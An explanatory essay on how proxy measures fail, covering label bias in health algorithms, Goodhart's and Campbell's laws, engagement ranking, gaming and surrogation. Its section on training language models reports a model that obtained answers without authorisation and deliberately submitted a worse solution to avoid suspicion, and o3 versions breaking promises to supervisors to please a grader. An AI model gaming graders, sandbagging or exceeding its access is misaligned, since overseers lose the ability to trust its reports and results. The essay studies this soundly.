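The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts only diagnosed illnesses, so it probably misses more illness in people who seldom see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict a stroke, though none is medically relevant to strokes. They indicate that someone uses a lot of health care, and such people's strokes are presumably more likely to be recorded. But if diagnoses miss more illness among Black patients, the true gap in health was wider than Obermeyer and colleagues reported, so this flaw does not undermine their main finding.

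Need is also an imperfect stand-in for the programme's goal, which is to give extra nursing to the patients it would help most. These are not necessarily the sickest, and finding them would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the extra nursing. Health systems avoid this harder problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest need benefit most.

It was also reasonable to predict cost because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. But according to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. Even a manager who cares mostly about the budget therefore has good reason to predict avoidable costs or chronic conditions instead.

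Changing the label has helped in other medical work. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) describes research on knee arthritis, which doctors grade from X-rays. The standard grade explains only about 10% of the variation in pain. Disadvantaged patients report more pain, and adjusting for the grade narrows the racial gap in pain only from 10.6 points to 9.7. A model trained to imitate the grade would leave the rest of the gap unexplained. The researchers instead trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, and it picked up visual signs that accounted for more of the gap, so some of the extra pain had a physical source that the grade missed.

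### Why ordinary checks miss the error

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured target is distinct from other kinds and "harder to detect". The health-cost study helps to explain why. A developer who tests the model's accuracy compares its scores with costs, and one who also tests for fairness may make the same comparison separately for each race. The model does well on both tests. Collecting data on more Black patients might help if the model had seen too few of them, but it would not correct a mismeasured target.

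Mullainathan compares the problem to a software bug, except that the bug is in the data. People believe a column records one thing when it records another. The people best placed to notice this are those who know how the records came about, and they are often not the data scientists.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) goes further and argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That seems too strong, because checking a score against diagnoses and blood tests is a standard test of convergent validity, and it is how the researchers found the problem. But a routine check could easily miss the difference between groups. Cost and illness rise together among patients as a whole, so somebody has to think of checking the scores separately for Black and White patients.

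A label can also mix two things that an institution should treat differently. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a system that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as its proxy. That label includes honest mistakes, and a model could predict it well by finding people who struggle with forms. Investigators later found that the system made systematically more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability.

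Researchers have begun to develop statistical tests for a wrong target, such as Coston's. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies another to the choice between cost and chronic conditions as the target, using records from only 1,024 patients.

### When more information makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available input can fail when the label contains systematic error. Developers often do this because they expect useful inputs to improve the model's predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

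Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood data to a model trained to predict arrests therefore makes its predictions more accurate for arrests but less accurate for crime.

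Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for inputs that enter a model linearly. The developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it tends to rise with the label but fall with the construct, or the reverse. If the label differs from the construct only by random error, the usual advice to include every input still holds.

Leaving information out of a model can help, as the example of two groups of patients with unequal access shows. Suppose the model is given accurate diagnoses of need but no past bills or anything else that distinguishes the groups. It will predict a cost of 0.85 × need for everyone, since 0.85 is the average level of access. Every individual prediction will be wrong, but the predictions will rank all 200 patients in exact order of need.

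Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in the synthetic data released with the health-cost study, which statistically resemble the original data. They trained one model to predict future cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128 of them, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients for the programme. A developer who had only cost as a label could therefore still have reduced the harm.

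Their evidence on crime is weaker. They had real data on 25,918 felony arrests, but nobody can observe all the offences people commit, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions and did harm under others. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) instead proposes modelling the relationship between the proxy and the true outcome. That also requires knowing, or at least assuming, something about how the error arises.

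### Missing outcomes

Every patient in the health-cost study had a recorded cost, but lenders and employers usually have no outcomes for the people they turned away. A model trained without those outcomes can make inaccurate predictions even when its label perfectly measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose a tutoring agency can tell after a year whether a tutor is good. It has 400 applicants, half of whom have a teaching certificate.

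1. The manager hired 100 of the certified applicants more or less at random, and 70 turned out to be good.
2. Of the 200 without a certificate, only 40 would have made good tutors. The manager gave them all a trial lesson and hired the 20 who taught best. Sixteen of those turned out to be good.
3. Nobody wrote down how the trial lessons went. The agency's files therefore show a success rate of 70% with a certificate and 80% without.
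4. A developer trains a model on the tutors the agency hired, and the model ranks applicants without a certificate higher. The held-out tutors come from the same files, so the test supports the 80% figure.
5. The agency replaces trial lessons with the model and hires uncertified applicants on its scores. About 20% of them turn out to be good.

The model has learned P(good | x, hired), the chance that somebody with the facts x was good given that the agency hired them. The agency needed P(good | x), the chance for any applicant with those facts. The two are equal if past hiring depended only on chance and on facts that the model also has. The trial lessons broke this condition. The data must also include past hires for each kind of applicant. If the agency had never hired anybody without a certificate, the model could only extrapolate from those who had one.

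Medical tests raise the same difficulty, since a result exists only if a doctor orders the test. Mullainathan describes a model that predicts whether tests on emergency patients will reveal a heart attack. Among tested patients, 1.8% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk tested positive, compared with 52% of the tenth with the highest. Many patients with high predicted risk were never tested. Their doctors may have been right not to test them, because doctors can see signs that are not in the model's data, as slides from a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference emphasise. The researchers therefore counted deaths and other adverse events among untested patients in the 30 days after the visit. Mullainathan concludes that doctors order many wasteful tests and also miss many patients who need one. The tutoring agency would find such a check much harder, since it has no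 record of how rejected applicants got on elsewhere.

### How decisions become the next training data

Once an institution starts using a model, the model's scores help determine which outcomes the institution records. Developers then build later models from the accumulated decisions and outcomes. Liu and colleagues include this cycle in their general account of automated decisions.

Scores that are too high can be corrected by later results. The agency's new uncertified tutors do badly, their results go into the files, and the next version of the model gives similar applicants lower scores. But scores that are too low can persist. Suppose the agency once hired five retired engineers, from a group in which 70% would make good tutors, and only two did well. (Two or fewer would do well by chance about 16% of the time.) The model estimates a success rate of 40%, so the agency stops hiring retired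 engineers and gets no new results that could raise the estimate. The agency can correct it only by hiring some of them despite their low scores, at the risk that they tutor badly.

Decisions can also alter the outcomes that an institution does record. In Autor's example, if the police watch a group more closely, its members acquire longer arrest records, which then seem to justify watching them more closely still. More data will not correct this error, because the extra data come from the same policing. Autor describes this mechanism but does not estimate its size, and such effects are not always large. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the care programme had changed enrolled patients' health enough to distort their comparison of Black and White patients, and ruled out a large effect.

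## Why selecting hard on a proxy loses the goal

Random errors cancel out in an average, but not when an institution picks the people with the highest scores. A person can score highly because they are good or because an error favoured them, and the very highest scores usually come from both. Choosing people by score therefore also selects for error. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell each noticed that measures tend to fail once institutions rely on them, which is now known as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

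### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, and the limits were lifted in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the Bank's preferred measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimated relationship implied.

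In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this to the policy change itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed. The relationship for a narrower measure of money stayed stable. In most developed countries, the relationship for the central bank's preferred measure almost always broke down worst.

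Goodhart described this pattern in a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper appeared again in a 1984 collection as *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997.

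The psychologist Donald Campbell, who came to the problem through evaluating social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). The more people use an indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In the text, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one example, Chicago officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

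Goodhart's footnote is older than Campbell's 1976 paper, but Campbell had presented a version of that paper in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms As Experiments*, had already warned that indicators tend to become "the goal of social action" in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently and that Campbell was first. That seems right for the general idea, even if nobody can show that the 1974 version contained the famous sentence.

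Goodhart's law is broader than Campbell's, which concerns people under pressure to produce good figures. Goodhart's covers any relationship that collapses under pressure, including some that collapse without anybody behaving differently.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal. The examples in the table apply them to the school that hires tutors based on their client ratings.

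| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores contain error as well as quality | The top-rated tutor is good, but also had unusually generous clients |
| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds | Ratings rise with good teaching up to 4.7, but only tutors who do the homework themselves get 5.0 |
| Causal | The institution changes something that affects the score but not the goal | The school makes the rating form more cheerful, and ratings rise |
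| Adversarial | Other people use the proxy for their own ends | Tutors ask only satisfied clients to fill in the form |

Several of these failures often happen together. In a causal failure, the institution's own action undoes the relationship it relied on. For example, if somebody uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, building many in one area will change the wind. Adversarial failures depend on people changing their behaviour. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models one kind, in which people pay a known cost to alter the facts that a model uses to judge them. Regressional and extremal failures can result from selection alone.

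### The regression effect

Let U be the proxy, V the goal and e the error:

U = V + e

Suppose V and e are independent and both standard normal, so each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can then derive the expected quality of a tutor who scores u in three steps.

1. The tutor's quality and error add up to u, so their expected values at that score must also add up to u.
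2. Quality and error have the same distribution, and swapping them would leave the total unchanged. Neither can have a higher expected value than the other.
3. Each is therefore half the score: E[V | U = u] = u/2.

If V and e are both normal but have different variances, the expected share of the score that comes from V is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) instead of half. This share is larger when the proxy has less error.

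Suppose the school hires the top 1% of a very large pool by proxy score. The top 1% of a normal distribution average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so these tutors average 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.8 on the proxy. Their average quality is half of that, about 1.9. If the school could have ranked applicants directly by quality, its hires would have averaged about 2.7.

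A school that takes the scores at face value will therefore expect its new tutors to be twice as good as they are. It will still have done much better than if it had hired at random, which would give an average of 0. The regression effect makes the benefit of selection smaller than it seems, but it does not make selection harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Its remedy is to "just use Bayes", which means discounting each score according to how much error it probably contains. Discounting corrects the school's expectations, but it can change the ranking only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Tutor A scores 2.0 on a handful of ratings, with an error variance of 1, and Tutor B scores 1.5 on many ratings, with an error variance of 0.25. A's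 expected quality is 2.0 × 1/2 = 1.0, and B's is 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, so the school should prefer B.

### When very large errors are not rare enough

The calculation above used a normal distribution for the errors, which makes very large errors very rare. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is almost certainly made up of about 5 from each. Average quality with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely.

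The result is very different if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that chance is 1/x² for every x above 1. Then one error in a hundred is above 10, while quality is above 5 only about three times in ten million. Nearly every score of 10 comes from a large error, and an applicant with that score has an expected quality of only about 0.3. At a score of 30, expected quality is about 0.1, so an applicant who scores 30 is probably worse than one who scores 10.

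A cruder example shows that selection can work well and then suddenly fail. Suppose 100,000 people apply and the proxy measures their quality perfectly, except that a clerical error adds 10 to the score of one applicant in a thousand. The table gives the average quality of the people selected, in standard deviations.

| Share selected | Ranking by the goal itself | Proxy with normal error | Proxy with rare clerical slips |
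|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the people selected are the 100 with clerical slips, who are no better than average. Yet across all applicants, this proxy has a correlation of 0.95 with quality, compared with 0.71 for the proxy with normal error. An overall correlation mostly reflects ordinary cases, which a strict selection almost entirely excludes.

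El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results about the correlation between proxy and goal among the people selected. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can become negative. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation. This minimum is just under half of the candidates if ρ is 0.9, and 14% if ρ is 0.99. Choosing only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their formula would allow a school to pick one candidate out of tens of billions at a correlation of 0.99.

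These limits are stricter than many institutions need. With clerical slips, the rule would forbid selecting fewer than about 32% of applicants, though the top 1% are still very good on average. The correlation within that 1% is negative because the applicants with slips rank highest, so the scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for choosing from it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore track the average of the goal as well as the correlation. They call a case "benign" when the correlation falls to zero but the average of the goal keeps rising, as happens with normal errors.

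Most of this mathematics assumes that error is independent of the goal. According to a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online analysis that reached a similar condition on the tails, this is implausible because a proxy typically behaves differently in different domains. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and find that when goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes how fast the goal rises but never makes it fall. They also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur with the lowest values of the goal. Selecting on the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety, even though heavy tails are a warning sign.

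### Beyond the range of past data

Extremal failure doesn't require random error. Suppose a school has records of pupils who had one, two or three hours of tutoring a week and gained 4.5, 8 and 10.5 points respectively on a test. A straight line fits these figures well, at about 3 points an hour. A scheduling program that maximises the line's prediction will give every pupil as much tutoring as the timetable allows. At eight hours a week, the line predicts a gain of about 26 points.

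But suppose the true gain from h hours is 5h − 0.5h², because pupils get tired. Eight hours then produce 8 points, no more than two hours did, and the best choice would have been five hours, for 12.5 points. The effect of tiredness was too small to notice in the past data, but it is large at the eight hours the program chose. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*.

The other kind of extremal failure is a *change in regime*, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was built for and too low above it. No amount of data on moderate winds would reveal this. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

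A proxy can remain useful under strong selection if its very large errors are much rarer than equally large differences in the goal, and if those errors don't mostly occur where the goal is poorly met. The people or options selected must also resemble cases in which somebody has compared the proxy with the goal. To check these conditions, the school would have to find out how much the pupils of its very highest-rated tutors learn, because evidence about ordinary tutors would not be enough.

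### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies select far more strictly than schools do, because a user sees only a few of the posts available. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm used engagement as a proxy for what users wanted to see. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes, and showed people the posts that scored best on those predictions.

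*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this proxy on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

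Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that this kind of ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding at its own objective.

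These results fit a proxy whose error depends on a tweet's content. Anger seems to make people respond to a tweet without making them want more like it, so selecting for responses also selects for anger. Strong selection makes this systematic target error worse. The study compares two rankings at a single point in time, however, so it does not show the proxy getting worse as selection gets stronger. Its participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

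The researchers then ranked the same twenty or so tweets by users' stated preferences. The top ten contained less anger and less hostility overall. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and here they may favour opinions users already hold. With so few tweets to choose from, the result may not hold on a platform that can pick from millions.

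### Training language models on approval

The problem is clearer in language models, because training can optimise a score much harder than any hiring committee can. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people judge a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for the goal of helpful answers.

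*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is an early study of what happens when this training goes too far. It compared the proxy score with a "gold" score that stood in for true quality. In one of its examples, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The experiments were not expected to capture adversarial effects, because the models could not manipulate the proxy on purpose. The paper warned that its results might stop holding once models could.

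Developers usually limit the damage with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether this works depends on how rare extreme errors in the reward are. If the error is light-tailed, meaning extreme errors are very rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best models reach any level of usefulness. If it is heavy-tailed, some models can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

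By 2026, researchers had evidence of the adversarial behaviour that the 2022 study left out. Newer models train largely on tasks such as programming, where an automated *grader* scores each attempt. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where they try to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that aims for high scores behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

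Their method separates the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
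4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The models were saved versions from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. At an early stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late stage, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts.

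The result is unlikely to come from later versions simply absorbing documents more readily. Højmark and colleagues checked this with harmless conflicts over programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over 14 programming tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the effect changed little from version to version.

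They also studied gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Documents about the grader's preferences shifted the model's behaviour towards those preferences by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

These experiments show that training on a score can change a model's aims as well as its answers. More training on the same grader would not correct the change in aims, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks. Where the grader makes mistakes, that model scores higher than one that does what the developers intended. The experiments don't measure how often released models break promises. The o3 versions had no safety training, the beliefs were deliberately false, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

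## How people respond when a measure decides their pay or prospects

A proxy can fail under strong selection even if the people it ranks don't know about it. Once tutors learn that ratings decide who keeps a job or earns a bonus, they also have a reason to change how they work. Some will teach better, but others will neglect whatever clients don't notice, avoid difficult pupils or plead for five stars, and a few may write their own reviews. The management scholar Steven Kerr called the employer's mistake the folly of "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

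### Moving effort to the measured work

The most common response is to shift effort towards what is measured, which involves no dishonesty. When Americans debated paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that explains when the opponents are right.

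In a simple version, a worker divides effort between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. The employer pays a fixed amount β plus a bonus at rate α on the measured task:

wage = β + α × t₂

The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. People enjoy doing some work, so the burden is lowest when the total is above zero.

Suppose a tutor spends t₁ hours explaining ideas, which isn't measured, and t₂ hours drilling pupils for a weekly quiz, which is. Pupils need both, so the value of the tutoring is √(t₁ × t₂). The tutor's cost is (t₁ + t₂ − 10)²/2, which is zero at 10 hours in total and rises if the tutor works more or less than that.

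1. On a fixed wage, the tutor works the 10 hours that are most comfortable. Any split costs the same, so the tutor is willing to follow the school's wishes. The school asks for 5 hours of each, which yields √25 = 5.
2. The school then adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of drill. An hour of explaining is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, so the tutor stops explaining.
3. The tutor adds hours of drill until one more would cost as much as it earns. The cost of an extra hour is t₁ + t₂ − 10, which reaches 2 at a total of 12.
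4. The tutor now does 12 hours of drill and none of explaining. This yields √(0 × 12) = 0, and the school pays a bonus of 24 for it.

A smaller bonus would be no safer, because even at a rate of 0.1 the tutor would do 10.1 hours of drill and explain nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such cases the best bonus is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Measuring the drill more accurately would not change this.

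The proof needs strong assumptions. The unmeasured task must be essential and impossible for the employer to measure. The two tasks must compete fully for the worker's effort. The worker must also be willing to do a useful amount of work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed wage would produce nothing either.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings, whose buyers can specify and check quality more easily, often do reward it. The model also fits the fast-food industry, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue but managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, while a manager does not. These comparisons are suggestive, but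 other differences could explain the contracts. Homeowners, for example, often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

### Choosing easier cases

Workers can also raise their scores by changing whom they work with. Suppose the school judges tutors by how many of their pupils pass an exam. Strong pupils pass 85% of the time without a tutor and 90% with one, while weak pupils pass 20% of the time without a tutor and 50% with one. A tutor with ten strong pupils can expect nine passes and a tutor with ten weak pupils only five, so the first gets the better score. But the first tutor adds only half a pass on average, while the second adds three.

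American transplant centres may face a similar temptation. A national registry rates them on deaths among waiting patients, the rate of transplants and whether transplanted organs survive for a year. According to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), one failed operation can hurt a centre's rating more than a success helps it, so centres have a reason to refuse risky matches. The registry adjusts for risk, but perhaps not enough. Large centres accept a smaller share of the hearts they are offered than small centres do, but this is weak evidence that they are responding to ratings, because they receive far more offers and can wait for another.

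The evidence is stronger for the organisations that distribute donated organs. Since 2021, regulators have monitored how many organs each organisation wastes. If an organ is at risk of spoiling, the organisation may skip the waiting list and offer it directly to a centre of its choice, which also saves work. The share of kidneys allocated out of order rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The number of discarded organs also rose, which casts doubt on whether these exceptions were necessary. In 2025 federal officials began to scrutinise the exceptions, and the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Before-and-after figures can't rule out other causes, but the speed of both changes suggests the organisations were responding to what officials monitored.

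### Gaming a known rule

Gaming means raising a measured score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) distinguishes gaming from becoming more eligible and from correcting an algorithm's mistake, both of which can benefit everyone. A tutor who pleads for five stars is gaming the ratings, while one who learns to explain fractions better is improving. A tutor who gets the agency to remove a review meant for somebody else is correcting an error.

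Heart transplantation in the United States is an example of apparent gaming. Since 2018, patients waiting for a heart have been placed in six priority tiers that are supposed to reflect urgency, based partly on the device supporting them. A temporary balloon pump in the aorta puts a patient in the second tier, whereas a durable implanted pump usually means the fourth. After the change, the proportion of patients who had a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues regard this as part of a wider "device game". Some of the additional patients may have needed the balloon pump for medical reasons, so we can't tell from the increase how much gaming took place. But the pump can cause bleeding and restrict blood flow to other organs, so any patient who received one only to gain priority was exposed to those risks.

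Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this kind of response as a game. An institution publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if doing so costs less than 2. The researchers' example is a school that selects children by the number of books at home, because it correlates highly with success at school. Parents can raise that number by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

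Suppose the school requires 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family with 60 books buys another 40 for 1.6. A family with 50 would have to spend 2, so it doesn't buy any. The school therefore ends up admitting every family that started with more than 50. It can restore the intended cut-off of 100 by requiring 150, but then a family with 120 books, which the school always meant to admit, must buy 30 more.

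The higher threshold also affects families unequally. If money is tighter for some of them, so that a book costs them the equivalent of 0.08, they can add fewer than 25 books and must start with more than 125. Earlier research discussed in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can affect groups unequally even when it ignores group membership.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs behave like the price of books, where each collection has a value regardless of how the family acquired it. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier in tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was inaccurate. They assume that people calculate their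 best response, but *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that real manipulation differs substantially from this.

An institution could instead stop using features that people can manipulate, but these often contain useful information. American credit scores count cards on which an applicant is an authorised user, someone who may use the card without being liable for the debt. For a fee, "credit repair" companies add applicants to a stranger's old, well-kept account. According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), scoring companies have traditionally counted these accounts anyway because the law requires lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records don't indicate which authorised users are spouses.

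### Falsifying records

When people game a rule, the record may still be true. The patients did have balloon pumps, and the attic does contain books. Falsification makes the record wrong, which also misleads anyone who later uses it for another purpose. For example, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to sell more products to each customer, opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

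All-or-nothing targets make small lies especially rewarding. A tutor who needs an average rating of 4.5 for a bonus and has 4.4 can get the whole bonus by inventing one or two reviews, while a tutor on 3.0 would have to invent dozens. In laboratory studies of pay, people cheated more under a target than under other kinds of performance pay, and they cheated more often when their real output was close to the target.

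Gaming can be hard to distinguish from falsification. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Insurers hire contractors to search medical charts for additional diagnoses. Some of these may be real illnesses that a doctor forgot to code, and others may be exaggerated. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this "upcoding" would cost the government an extra $40 billion in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients.

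Officials have responded by removing some diagnoses that are vulnerable to manipulation from the payment formula, including a form of malnutrition, and by giving related diabetes diagnoses the same weight so that insurers gain nothing by recording the more serious one. Kaur and colleagues prove that it is generally a mistake to remove diagnoses just because insurers can manipulate them. If a diagnosis predicts costs well and the remaining ones are about as easy to exaggerate, the formula may work better with it included. Removing it makes more sense when another diagnosis that is harder to exaggerate provides much of the same information.

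### Treating the measure as the goal

People who game a score usually know that it isn't the goal, but others lose sight of the difference. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term *surrogation* for managers acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. A manager whose job is to satisfy customers, for example, might come to think that a higher survey score is the same as greater satisfaction. In two experiments, surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped to select the strategy.

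The study *Surrogation* found that merely having a measure was enough for people to confuse it with the objective it stands for, even when their pay didn't depend on it. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared brain activity when people read about measures and about strategic objectives. The difference resembled the one between concrete and abstract words. That fits the idea that a measure is easier to keep in mind than an objective, though brain activity alone can't show that this is why people confuse the two.

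In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a broader effect that reaches people's private lives. It occurs when someone has rich or still-forming values, an institution or technology offers a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate the person's reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. For example, two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives refused to go to the opera with her on holiday because it would not add enough to their step counts.

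Nguyen's main case is the *US News & World Report* ranking of law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, schools had different missions, and applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, schools that pursued goals outside the formula fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Most abandoned their missions. Nguyen attributes the schools' behaviour to perverse incentives, because administrators could dislike the ranking and still have to follow it. The students are the better example of value capture, because most seemed to want the "best" school for its own sake and let the ranking define "best".

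This evidence comes partly from online discussions, where it is hard to tell students who care about rank itself from those who know that employers care about it. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries, avoids that difficulty because no reward depends on a country's position. Governments still became intensely interested in their positions, although the index is published with a long report warning that it grossly oversimplifies the quality of life.

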